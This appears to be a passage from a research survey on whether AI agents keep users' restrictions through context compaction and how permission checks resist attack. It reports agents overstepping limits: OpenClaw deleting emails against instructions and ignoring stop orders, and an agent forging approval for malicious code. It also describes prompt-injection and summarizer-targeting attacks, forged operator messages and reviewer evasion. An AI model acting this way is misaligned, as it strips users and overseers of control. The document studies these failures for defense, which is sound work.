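Suppose a record of Maya's dinner has ten entries. Nine are correct, but the tenth, "Maya has approved the deposit", is false. The record is 90% faithful, yet the agent may spend money without her consent. A strict score, which like joint goal accuracy requires every entry to be right, would be 0. Most research on summaries officially uses the strict definition, but people don't seem to apply it when they judge summaries. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) compared human verdicts on whole summaries with sentence-by-sentence verdicts from five models. In two of four widely used datasets, the human verdicts matched the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than the strict score. This held for all five models. The evidence from the other two datasets was mixed.

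They also looked at summaries that people had labeled faithful but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. A human reviewer examined 78 of these sentences and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. The sample is small, but it suggests a problem with automatic judges too. Researchers often choose a judge because it agrees with human verdicts on whole summaries, so the judge may also label a summary faithful when one of its sentences is false.

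The strict score doesn't fully solve the problem, because it counts an invented vegetarian menu the same as an invented approval. A better measure for permission checks would be the share of records that contain at least one permission the user never gave. Zhan and colleagues' test comes closest, since it scores only the statement the later action depends on.

Some memory systems try to prevent additions when they write the record. The instructions in *MemBubble* (2026) forbid storing anything about a user without a word-for-word quotation from that user to support it. *Learning User-Aware Recall* (2026) stores each item with its speaker, the turns it came from, and whether it is certain or speculative. Ordinary code can check that a quotation appears in the user's messages, which would expose many inventions and misattributions without a judge. But this check can't establish whether the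 quotation supports the entry. "Maya has approved the deposit" would pass with the quotation "looks good" even if she was responding to something else. Catching that mistake requires the record to include the message she was answering.

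## Do the user's restrictions survive when a long conversation is compressed?

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." OpenClaw started deleting emails anyway. It removed hundreds, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Yue sent "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone, but the deletions continued until she ran to the host computer and shut the agent down.

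Yue blamed compaction, in which a summary replaces the older part of a conversation. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, she wrote that the same routine had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. This is plausible, but it is her own diagnosis. She had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she told another user that she might have missed something. Losing the original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the orders to stop that she sent while it was deleting.

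Yue may not have known at the time that compaction had happened. OpenClaw's documentation (*Sessions and memory*) describes compaction as silent unless the user turns on notifications.

### When compaction happens and what it favors

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, describe the usual trigger this way:

ℓ(Hₜ) ≥ α · L

Hₜ is the conversation up to turn t, ℓ(Hₜ) is its length in tokens, L is the most tokens the model can take in, and α is a fraction the developer chooses. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts α at 0.90 to 0.95 in most systems. Some developers compact much earlier, after as few as 5,000 tokens, to save money and time.

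In Wang and colleagues' tests, summaries were on average 182 times shorter than the original conversations, which were about 100,000 tokens long. The summarizing model has to leave out almost everything, and it is instructed to keep what will help the agent continue. A standard prompt from Anthropic lists the current state, next steps and lessons learned, with no mention of restrictions. OpenClaw's prompt does have a heading for the user's constraints and preferences.

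Such a heading doesn't guarantee that the model will fill it in correctly. Salle and colleagues suggest that models keep what they need to continue a task, whereas a restriction is needed only to continue it correctly. If a summary of Maya's conversation left out the number of guests, her agent would soon have to look for it or ask, but if the summary left out "book nothing until I say so", the agent could carry on without noticing that anything was missing.

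### Repeating the inbox incident

Wang and colleagues recreated Yue's situation with a simulated inbox of 460 emails. They told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to suggest deletions but not make them until told to. After about 100,000 tokens, the same model summarized the conversation using OpenClaw's prompt. A scripted user then sent messages such as "Keep going." and never approved a deletion.

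| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorized deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the restriction restated | 13 of 100 |

The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the restriction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). These rates are less precise than they look because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different messages. "Keep going" is also easy to misread when the summary has turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting emails, as happened in one session.

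Restating the restriction helped, but the agent still broke it in some cases. In one, it wrote something resembling an approval itself and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and issued the deletion call at the same time. These failures show that an agent can break a restriction that is in its context, though a stronger model might do better.

### How many restrictions survive?

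To measure losses more broadly, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 standing instructions, such as to draft emails without sending them or to use metric units. They inserted each into 150 long conversations and used a model to check whether the summary still contained it. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of the instructions.

That average covers very different methods. Two of the eight don't write a summary at all. One keeps only the last five turns and the other strips out words, and both lost practically everything. Without them, the average is about 23%. The summarizing model, its prompt and the type of conversation all made a large difference:

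| Summarizing model and prompt | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini did better in most cases, even though its conversations were more than twice as long. But one model, using the same prompt, kept 98% of instructions in web research and fewer than 7% in chat.

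Within a given setup, retention falls sharply as conversations get longer. The open-weight models kept up to about 90% of instructions in tool-use conversations of 10,000 tokens, but at most 36% at 100,000 tokens. The summaries were about the same length in both cases, so those of the longer conversations had to cover far more material in the same space. Instructions at the start of a conversation, where users tend to set ground rules, were the most likely to be lost. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of instructions from the first user message in tool-use conversations, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction.

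More forceful wording helps a little. In tool-use conversations with Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9% of plainly worded instructions and 22% of those introduced as "an important constraint". Adding that the instruction applied for the rest of the session raised this only to 24%. Repeating an instruction also helped, but the benefit leveled off by about 30 repetitions, which is more than most users would type.

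### Constraints in real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues found much better retention in 44 real sessions between people and Claude Code. They had a model list the constraints that the user had stated and that still applied when compaction occurred, then check each against the summary. Of 269 constraints, 81% survived. The losses were uneven:

| Type of constraint | Example | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
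| Feature requirement | Show a warning under this condition | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Don't touch this file | 36.8% |
| All types | | 19% |

With a stricter judge from another company, the overall loss was 24.5%, with the same broad pattern. An agent that forgets a feature requirement can often recover it by rereading its own code, since the feature is part of the product, but an instruction to pause for review leaves no trace in the code. Restrictions on what an agent may do are mostly process instructions or scope exclusions, so the 81% figure is too optimistic for a permission check.

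The 81% survival rate is also for each constraint separately. The users had about six active constraints per session, and if each survived independently, all six would survive only 28% of the time.

### Why 17% in one study and 81% in the other?

The two studies counted different things as constraints. More than a third of the constraints in the coding sessions were feature requirements, which Wang and colleagues would generally treat as part of the task. But this explains little of the gap, because about 74% of the other constraints survived too. The studies also judged survival differently. Salle and colleagues counted a constraint as surviving if the summary clearly implied it, while Wang and colleagues required the summary to state it as an instruction, even if paraphrased.

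Another difference is that Wang and colleagues made each long chat by joining about 128 separate conversations on similar topics, with the instruction in the first. Hardly anything afterward referred to the instruction, so the text gave a summarizer few signs that it still mattered. In a real coding session, the user and agent usually stay on the same project, and the agent may repeat a constraint as it works.

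That can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 restrictions that people had written in real reports of software problems, using complete records of agents working on those problems. No method kept more than 28.6% of them, far below 81%, even though the restrictions were natural and the coding sessions were unbroken.

The summarizing model is therefore probably a major cause. Wang and colleagues mostly used small or open-weight models, while the real sessions used whatever models Claude Code was running. Neither study ran the other's models on its own conversations, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. A developer who wants to know how many restrictions a particular agent loses has to test it.

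### Losses over repeated compactions

A long-running agent may compact its conversation many times, and each new summary builds on the previous one. If one summary omits a restriction, later summaries can't restore it unless the user repeats it or the agent finds it elsewhere.

Salle and colleagues measured how many of a user's restrictions are lost in summaries on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. The opening message sets three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, even though the summarization prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

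Part of the rise may come from a change in which models the average includes. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. It also compacted almost six times as often at the earliest compaction setting, so it contributed more of the late summaries. But *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) also found that rule violations became more common with repeated compaction. Agents broke a rule in none of the runs without compaction and in 78% of runs after four rounds.

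Developers who choose a compaction method by task scores alone can easily miss the loss of these rules. In Salle and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on their tasks whether compaction came early or late.

### Does a lost restriction lead to a forbidden action?

A restriction can disappear from a summary without causing harm. In the real coding sessions, half of the lost constraints whose outcome the researchers could assess never became relevant again. Among constraints that did become relevant, agents violated 7 of 24 lost ones (29%) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). On ProgramBench, violations followed 0.6% of omitted rules and 0.3% of preserved ones. Both differences are in the expected direction, but either could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 also did most of its cheating before the first compaction, when the full rules were still in its context.

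Chen tested the danger more directly by giving an agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company or never spending more than $100, then a series of harmless tasks, and finally a request that broke the rule. With the full conversation available, none of the seven models complied with the request. After one compaction, they complied 30% of the time, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. When they had never received the rule, they complied 47% of the time.

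Whether agents followed the rule depended on whether the summary kept it. In 405 runs where a second model checked the summaries, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. Some of these runs included text meant to make the summarizer omit the rule, but Chen also edited summaries by hand to isolate the cause. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when it was removed from a summary, and never when it was restored to the same summary.

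Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. These are the violation rates for three models on rules specific to a company:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe in the main test because it wrote good summaries. When it had to act on DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in about half the runs. The acting model also matters, since Claude complied much less often than DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries, but no acting model made up for a bad summary. Each cell covers only 15 runs, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones. Many systems use a cheaper model for summaries than for the main work, and these results suggest this can lead an otherwise careful agent to break the user's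 restrictions.

The type of rule also matters. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, but by only 6 points for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's Social Security number. Most of a user's own restrictions are arbitrary too. A model's training wouldn't make it refuse to pay a $200 restaurant deposit, so only Maya's instruction prevents the payment.

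Chen's rates still can't be applied directly to users like Maya, because a company policy binds the employee who makes the later request, while Maya can lift her own restriction. If she says "book nothing until I say so" and later writes "book it", the agent should book. The danger for her is that the agent will act without such a message, as it did in the inbox experiment.

### Restrictions that agents overlook without compaction

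Avoiding compaction wouldn't solve the whole problem. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested conversations of only about 6,000 tokens, with the restriction still in the text. In one example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After a long discussion of other things, the user asks the agent to resume the cleanup.

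GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 1.0% of runs when the user repeated the restriction at that point, and in 12.4% when the user didn't. In short conversations, the rate was 1.0% either way. The model could evidently follow the restriction, but it sometimes failed to connect an old instruction with the resumed task.

A small risk of a violation adds up if an agent keeps working. Shen and colleagues show that this holds even if the opportunities for a violation aren't independent. If the chance is at least 1% every time, a violation becomes more likely than not after 69 opportunities. An agent that sorts email all day could reach that number quickly.

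### Keeping restrictions outside the summary

The simplest fix is to tell the summarizing model to preserve every restriction. Wang and colleagues tried this on their chat conversations, but the summaries still left out most restrictions. The share kept rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with a Qwen model.

It works much better to store the restrictions somewhere that compaction can't touch. Wang and colleagues built an extractor that works like this:

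1. After each user message, a small model looks for instructions that should stay in force. It also reads the agent's previous message, so that it can interpret phrases like "do that going forward".
2. It writes each new instruction as one sentence, with a short quotation from the user as evidence.
3. The system adds the instruction to a separate list, unless it is already there.
4. Whenever compaction occurs, the system attaches the whole list to the end of the summary.

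The list contained 90% to 95% of the planted instructions, depending on the type of conversation. When the agent then had to choose between following an instruction and breaking it, it chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% when it had only the summary. Reading the user's messages took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens, and the extractor needed no special training.

Chen's version, Constraint Pinning, copies rules word for word into protected storage and puts them back after every compaction. In the main test, this added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. The agents didn't become overcautious either, completing 99% of permitted actions with pinning, compared with 90% when the rule was left in an ordinary conversation.

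An agent should reload the user's restrictions from their original source each time the conversation is compressed, because a summary of a summary can gradually change them. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that surrounds an agent's model, recommends doing this for standing rules. It also describes systems that keep the user's messages word for word up to a size limit, but one huge pasted document can fill that space.

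How a system presents the stored restrictions also affects whether the agent follows them. In one test in *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), agents satisfied 10 of 19 constraints from earlier sessions when they received their stored notes in the usual form. They satisfied 18 of 19 when the system rewrote the notes as standing instructions and told them that these were still in force. Presenting the notes as a general summary of key points didn't help (8 of 20). The samples are small, but the results suggest that an agent needs to be told that an old instruction still applies.

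Claude Code users can store restrictions and other lasting instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, and Anthropic's documentation explains that most of the material loaded at the start of a session reloads after compaction. But Anthropic warns that Claude treats these instructions as context, not as enforced settings. To block an action whatever the model decides, the user has to set up a hook, a small program that runs before the tool call. After deleting Yue's emails, OpenClaw reported that it had saved to memory a "hard rule" to get explicit approval before acting. Saving such a rule protects it from the next compaction but doesn't force the agent to follow it.

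Shen and colleagues therefore combine a reminder with a check. Their system, STAR-Guard, stores each restriction's scope, the kind of action that triggers it, and the rule itself. When the user starts or resumes a task, a model finds the stored restrictions that apply and adds them to the request. Before each action runs, a program checks it against those restrictions. If the rule requires a step such as getting approval, the program carries out that step first, or blocks the action if it can't.

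STAR-Guard cut GPT-5.5's rate of unsafe completions from 12.4% to zero and raised its rate of safe completions from 76.3% to 94.0%. Reminders alone cut the unsafe rate of a much smaller Qwen model from 31.1% to 4.3%, and the full system cut it to 1.9%.

### Recognizing, updating and retiring restrictions

Separate storage protects only the restrictions that a system recognizes. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, each planted instruction began with "For the rest of this session", which clearly signaled that it should last. Real users rarely write that. Under its prompt, the extractor must consider whether an instruction would still apply if the user raised an unrelated subject several turns later, and must discard uncertain cases and instructions that concern only the current task. "Book nothing until I say so" is about Maya's dinner and would be mostly irrelevant if she asked about the weather.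 An extractor that followed its prompt closely might leave out both this instruction and Yue's instruction about her inbox.

Even with the helpful wording, the extractor did worst on instructions about what the agent may do, which matter most for permission. It found 88% of these on average, compared with 97% of preferences such as using metric units. Loosening the prompt would catch more of them, but it would also record passing remarks as lasting rules, which would wrongly block the agent. The retention rate doesn't count those mistakes. Chen's method has a similar limit, because it needs a rule that the system can quote. If Maya wrote that her last assistant had booked a place without asking and it was a disaster, a person would understand that the agent should ask before booking, but the system would have no rule to pin.

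A system must also recognize when a stored restriction applies. STAR-Guard depends on a model to match restrictions to tasks, and its program checks only the restrictions the model selects. Suppose it has stored Maya's restriction with "booking" as the trigger. If the model doesn't classify paying a deposit as booking, the agent will get no reminder and the program will allow the payment.

Updating restrictions is harder still, because the procedure that Wang and colleagues describe only adds entries to the list. If Maya first asked the agent to check with her before spending more than $100 and later raised the limit to $200, the list would contain both limits, and the agent would have to work out which one is current. An update should replace the old entry, or at least mark it as no longer in force.

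The same problem arises when a restriction stops applying, as Maya's does for this booking once she writes "yes, book it and pay the $200". If the list still tells the agent to book nothing until she says so, and the next compaction drops her reply, the agent may ask her again or refuse to continue. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested this. The restrictions in their experiments stayed in force throughout, so their results show only how well separate storage preserves a restriction.

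Deleting entries more freely would bring back the original danger. If the system treats "looks good" as lifting the restriction, it will remove the one entry that could have stopped the payment, and a later summary won't show the mistake. It would be safer to keep the entry and record what lifted it, for which action, and in which message. The system must also verify that the message came from someone entitled to lift the restriction, since an attacker could try to forge one.

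Such a list can also include permissions. One of Wang and colleagues' 15 instructions tells the agent not to ask for confirmation before running commands, and their extractor would preserve this broad permission just as it would a ban. An outdated permission usually does more harm than an outdated restriction, so permissions should end with the task they were given for, while a system can keep restrictions until there is clear evidence that the user has lifted them.

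## Whose words should count, and can an attacker steer the result?

Besides Maya's messages, a long conversation contains the agent's replies, the web pages and emails it has read, notes from earlier sessions and sometimes messages from other agents. If a system treats all of this as evidence of her wishes, anyone who can write part of it can influence what the system infers she has allowed, without forging a message from her.

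Misleading text can add a goal to the task record, widen an existing goal, fake the user's consent or remove a restriction. Maya's record could go wrong in these ways:

| Source of the text | Effect on the record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Widens a goal | Maya falsely says her manager has raised the limit to $2,000 |
| The agent | Fakes consent | The agent writes that Maya has implicitly approved the deposit |
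| A tool result | Adds a goal | Text on a restaurant's website makes it seem that Maya wants a paid membership |
| Stored memory | Removes a restriction | A summary omits "book nothing until I say so" |
| Another agent | Fakes consent | A restaurant's booking agent reports that Maya has confirmed |

An attack on the record can do more damage than an attack on the agent. If a website tricks Maya's agent into trying to email her guest list to a stranger, a check with a correct record can still block the email. But if the website also gets the stranger recorded as someone who should receive the list, the check will let the email through.

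*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) describes an attack of this kind. A system that derived permissions from the user's request at first refused a recipient supplied by an attacker. Compaction then carried the attacker's data into the text the system used to derive its next permissions. The new policy included the attacker's recipient, so the check allowed that recipient while enforcing the policy correctly.

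An attacker who controls only material that the agent reads can also get a restriction removed. In Chen's experiments, GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after ordinary compaction, but it broke rules in 22% of runs when planted text targeted the model writing the summary. Chen then tried several versions of the attack on company-specific rules and kept the most successful one for each model. Agents broke the rules in 65% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 85% with GLM-5.1 and 100% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude had completely resisted the original version, so passing a test with one fixed attack is weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who keeps trying.

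Summaries can also gain instructions without an attacker. Willison quotes an OpenAI report about a model in training that ended a summary of its work with invented instructions, including that it need not be subservient to the user. OpenAI saw no change in the model's behavior afterward and called such cases extremely rare. But a system that derived permissions from that summary would have been reading instructions that no user wrote.

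### Taking authority only from trusted text

The main defenses are to let only trusted text grant authority, or to fix the permissions before the agent reads anything untrusted. Zhu and Wang take the first approach, and treat attachments, web pages, tool results, stored memory and the agent's own replies as untrusted.

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) takes the second approach. A planning model receives only the user's prompt and the list of tools. It specifies which tools the agent should use, in what order, and where the value of each argument may come from. If a value must come from a flight search, a value that an attacker planted in hotel listings doesn't count, even if the agent has read it.

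In a long conversation, an agent can easily lose track of where a value came from. It might copy a false account number from an email into its notes, and a few turns later the number looks like an established fact. SARA, the system in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), records the original source, so a value from an untrusted tool result doesn't gain authority by appearing again.

*ToolFence* (2026) labels each argument of a tool call as coming from the user, a tool or the model. A value gets the "user" label only if it appears word for word in the user's request. A second model then judges the call, with instructions to refuse a sensitive argument, such as a recipient, unless the user supplied it or pointed to where it could be found. For Maya's deposit, the $200 and the restaurant's account would both come from a tool, so they would count only if something she wrote referred to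 them.

Some systems apply the same principle to consent. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), a risky tool stays unavailable until the system has established certain facts, for example that the user has confirmed the recipient. Only designated components can establish these facts, using verified data or an explicit action by the user. If the text of an email could establish them, an attacker could forge the user's consent by sending an email.

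Labels help only if an attacker can't fake them. In *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether agents respect limits on authority, the software that runs the agent labels each document with its source and whether it is authenticated. The agent must ignore similar labels inside a document, along with any text claiming that someone has extended the agent's access.

However, the agent still reads the genuine labels as text. Willison describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell which found that models give more weight to the style of a text than to the markers showing who wrote it. Chen found a similar weakness in rules that the system protects from compaction and restores afterward. A message falsely attributed to the operator, the organization that runs the agent, overrode such a rule in 17% of runs. Stating that nothing in the conversation could override the rule reduced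 this only to 10%. Chen concludes that the operator's authority needs a channel outside the text the model reads.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* proves a more general limit on checks that read only text. Suppose a forged record and a genuine one contain exactly the same words. If a check permits the genuine one with probability p, it also permits the forged one with probability p. Its rates of wrongful permits and wrongful blocks on these two records therefore always add up to

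p + (1 − p) = 1

If a forged record has the same text as the genuine one, a check that never blocks the genuine record must also permit the forgery. If the texts differ slightly, the check can do better, but only as far as the differences allow. A better summary or a smarter detector doesn't remove this limit, because it still lacks information about where the text came from. The paper's remedy is a rule that once the user has named a payee, only the user's own words can change it.

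Users can also weaken this protection themselves. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* discusses a user who tells an agent to do whatever an email says. The system then trusts that email for the actions on its list of permitted tools. The agent couldn't do the task otherwise, but this gives whoever wrote the email some of the user's authority. If Maya says to pay whatever deposit is listed on the restaurant's invoice, the system can establish that she meant the invoice, but the invoice could still be fake.

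### What should the check read?

Even text that can't grant authority might help a check interpret what the user said, or mislead it. Anthropic's check for Claude Code reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic compared this choice with two alternatives:

| What the check receives | Result |
|---|---|
| User messages and tool calls | The version that Anthropic chose |
| The same, plus the agent's messages and tool results | Worse performance on overeager actions |
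| Tool calls only | Fewest wrongful permits, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for |

Anthropic suspects that the extra text makes the transcript harder to follow and gives the agent's version of events more influence on the verdict. El Helou and colleagues' results with deceptive agents are consistent with this, since CASA also reads the agent's messages. But Anthropic gives no figures for the comparison, and its set of overeager actions contains only 52 cases, so a few verdicts could explain the difference. The last result is less surprising, because a check can't determine what the user requested without the user's messages.

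Leaving out tool results also protects the check from prompt injection. Anthropic argues that the check rarely needs them. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to send passwords to an outside website, that action conflicts with the user's wishes whether or not the file is included in the check. The agent still reads tool results, so a separate detector scans them and adds a warning to any that look like an attack.

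OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice for Codex, its programming agent. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach, and a second model reviews requests to go beyond those limits. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning.

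*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt injection cases that involved running remote code, leaking secrets or uploading data. That rate fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious enough to block. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved.

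OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions and Anthropic's missed 17%, but these results don't settle which choice is better because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions. Trębacz and colleagues also found during testing that attackers could mislead OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands that the user had not approved. False consent can be valuable to an attacker because the reviewer can approve even high-risk actions if the user has given enough authorization, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

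The choice affects how a reviewer interprets Maya's "looks good". OpenAI's reviewer could read the message she was answering, while Anthropic's check would have to guess what she meant or block the call. But a reviewer that reads all of the agent's messages might also accept an unsupported claim from the agent, such as "Maya implicitly approved this earlier".

A compromise would be to give the check only the agent message that Maya answered, labeled as the agent's. The check could use that message to interpret her reply, but only the reply would count as authorization. Anthropic's comparison covers two other approaches, so it doesn't show how well this one would work. This approach also wouldn't help if the agent's proposal were misleading. If the agent has picked up a false account number from an email and included it in the proposal, Maya may well approve it.

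Codex has a more precise form of approval for actions that its reviewer has refused. The user can select a refused action from a list and approve it for one retry. The software then adds a marker for that action, and the reviewer takes the marker into account. The marker doesn't cover similar actions, and the reviewer can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of decision.

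### When one agent gives orders to another

Agents often hand part of a job to another agent, called a subagent. Suppose Maya's agent tells a subagent to book the Friday table and pay the $200 deposit. This message arrives where a user's message normally goes, so a check that relies on user messages will treat it as a clear instruction to pay. Maya's restriction will be missing from the subagent's conversation because she never spoke to the subagent.

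Anthropic recognized that every order from the main agent in Claude Code looks authorized to a subagent. Claude Code therefore checks the assignment when the main agent hands it over, while the user's own messages are still available for comparison. It can block the handoff if the user didn't ask for the work.

When the subagent returns its results, a second check reviews everything the subagent did, because something it read might have hijacked it. If the check finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results but still passes them on, so the main agent has to heed the warning.

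With several handoffs, the system has to identify whose authority an agent is using, for what task, and through which chain of delegation (*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*). The agent's name alone isn't enough. Zhu and Wang bind each certificate to a particular user and session, so another agent can't reuse it elsewhere. In Maya's case, the main agent should also pass on her restriction, and the system should label the order to pay as coming from that agent.

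Agents that aren't working for the same user can also interfere. During a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, an agent left a fake message telling the next agent that a proposed code change, which contained malicious code, had approval. This shows that an agent can fake approval without an outside attacker telling it to. Willison, who recounts the incident, notes that the agents had unrestricted internet access and that the institute had deliberately turned off some of the developers' safeguards, so it doesn't indicate how often ordinary agents do this.

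OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of how agents respond to such messages. While browsing, an agent could find a message board with instructions to reveal private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, and the newer GPT-6 Astra followed them in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behavior, so the 52% doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. Better training evidently helps, but a permission check still shouldn't count instructions on a message board as the user's authorization.

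### A user who builds up a false purpose

Trusting only the user's words doesn't protect against a user who is trying to deceive the check. Maya has little reason to trick an agent into spending her own money, but an employee may use a company agent whose credentials allow more than the employee is permitted to do. The employee could gradually convince the agent that an audit is under way, until exporting customer records looks like a routine part of the work.

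Every statement about the audit would come from an authenticated user, and no single message would have to look suspicious. The task record could summarize the conversation faithfully and still be wrong about the purpose, because the user had lied. Leaving out tool results might make the lie harder to detect, since they could include company records showing that nobody had ordered an audit.

OpenAI describes a similar difficulty with conversations about self-harm and violence, where typically no single message reveals harmful intent but the whole conversation can. It also tests its models against attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns. These tests measure whether a model gives harmful help, not whether it misjudges permission, but a permission check that judges each message separately would also miss intent that only the whole conversation reveals.

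Reading the whole conversation doesn't solve the problem either, because ordinary tasks also grow as people discover what they need. A real audit, for example, might begin with summaries and end with a request for the full records. A check that treats every gradual expansion as an attack would block many honest users.

A company can limit the damage by setting rules that no conversation can change. *SudoBench* models this with a list of permissions that the software sets at the start of a session, and Zhu and Wang's general permissions play the same role. Anthropic has added "hard denies" to auto mode for actions such as sending code or secrets outside the user's environment. The check is designed never to approve these, whatever the user says. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organizations can also add their own rules.

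Within those limits, an employee can still get a request approved by lying about its purpose. If the employee's role allows exports for audits, the system has to check whether there is an audit, using a source the employee doesn't control, such as the company's list of current audits or the manager who supposedly ordered it.

### How often do attacks get through?

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of prompt injection that it had commissioned from another company, Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. They counted an attack as successful if, outside the test, it would have led to an irreversible harmful action, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

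| Models and agent | With automatic review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But attacks hardly ever succeeded against Anthropic's models without auto mode either. If the 0.09% success rate covers the same three models with 720 attempts each, that is about two successful attacks in 2,160. Auto mode therefore had almost no attacks left to stop, so the test can't show how good its permission check is. Auto mode also includes the detector that scans tool results, and that detector could have stopped those two attacks by itself.

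The Codex results are better evidence that automatic review can help. At 720 attempts, the rates correspond to 137 successful attacks without review and 42 with it, a drop of about two thirds. Sandboxing may account for some of the drop, because Codex runs in a sandbox in Auto-review mode but not in the comparison mode.

The result of zero successes in 720 attempts is also less conclusive than it sounds, because the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, ten times each. Repeating a scenario is less informative than testing a new one, so attacks could still work in about 4% of similar scenarios. Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, whereas a real attacker would target the current one. The test used the same browser tools for both companies' agents and left out the safeguards in their own browser extensions. OpenAI had also released a newer version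 of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

Willison called for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result. Some encouraging evidence comes from a public challenge he describes, in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 without getting it to reveal its secrets. But he warns that thousands of failed attempts don't rule out a more sophisticated attack succeeding.

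A successful attack on auto mode followed within weeks. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of attempts, depending on the variant. He ran each of the three variants only five times, so the rates are imprecise. Willison later agreed with a reader that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, so it doesn't directly contradict the Trajectory Labs result. By Rehberger's account, Anthropic replied that auto mode relies on a best-effort check and is "not a security guarantee". Trębacz and colleagues give the same warning about OpenAI's reviewer.

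OpenAI's later results also show large improvements in the agent itself. In the company's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Since an attacker can usually try more than once, these estimates are closer to the real risk than a single-attempt success rate.

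All of these tests count harmful outcomes, but they don't record whether an attack worked by persuading the agent or by changing a check's inference about what the user had allowed. To measure the second kind of attack, testers would have to plant false approvals and altered restrictions in long conversations, let the system compact them, and compare the resulting permissions with what the user actually said.

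## When the user's wishes are unclear, should the system ask?

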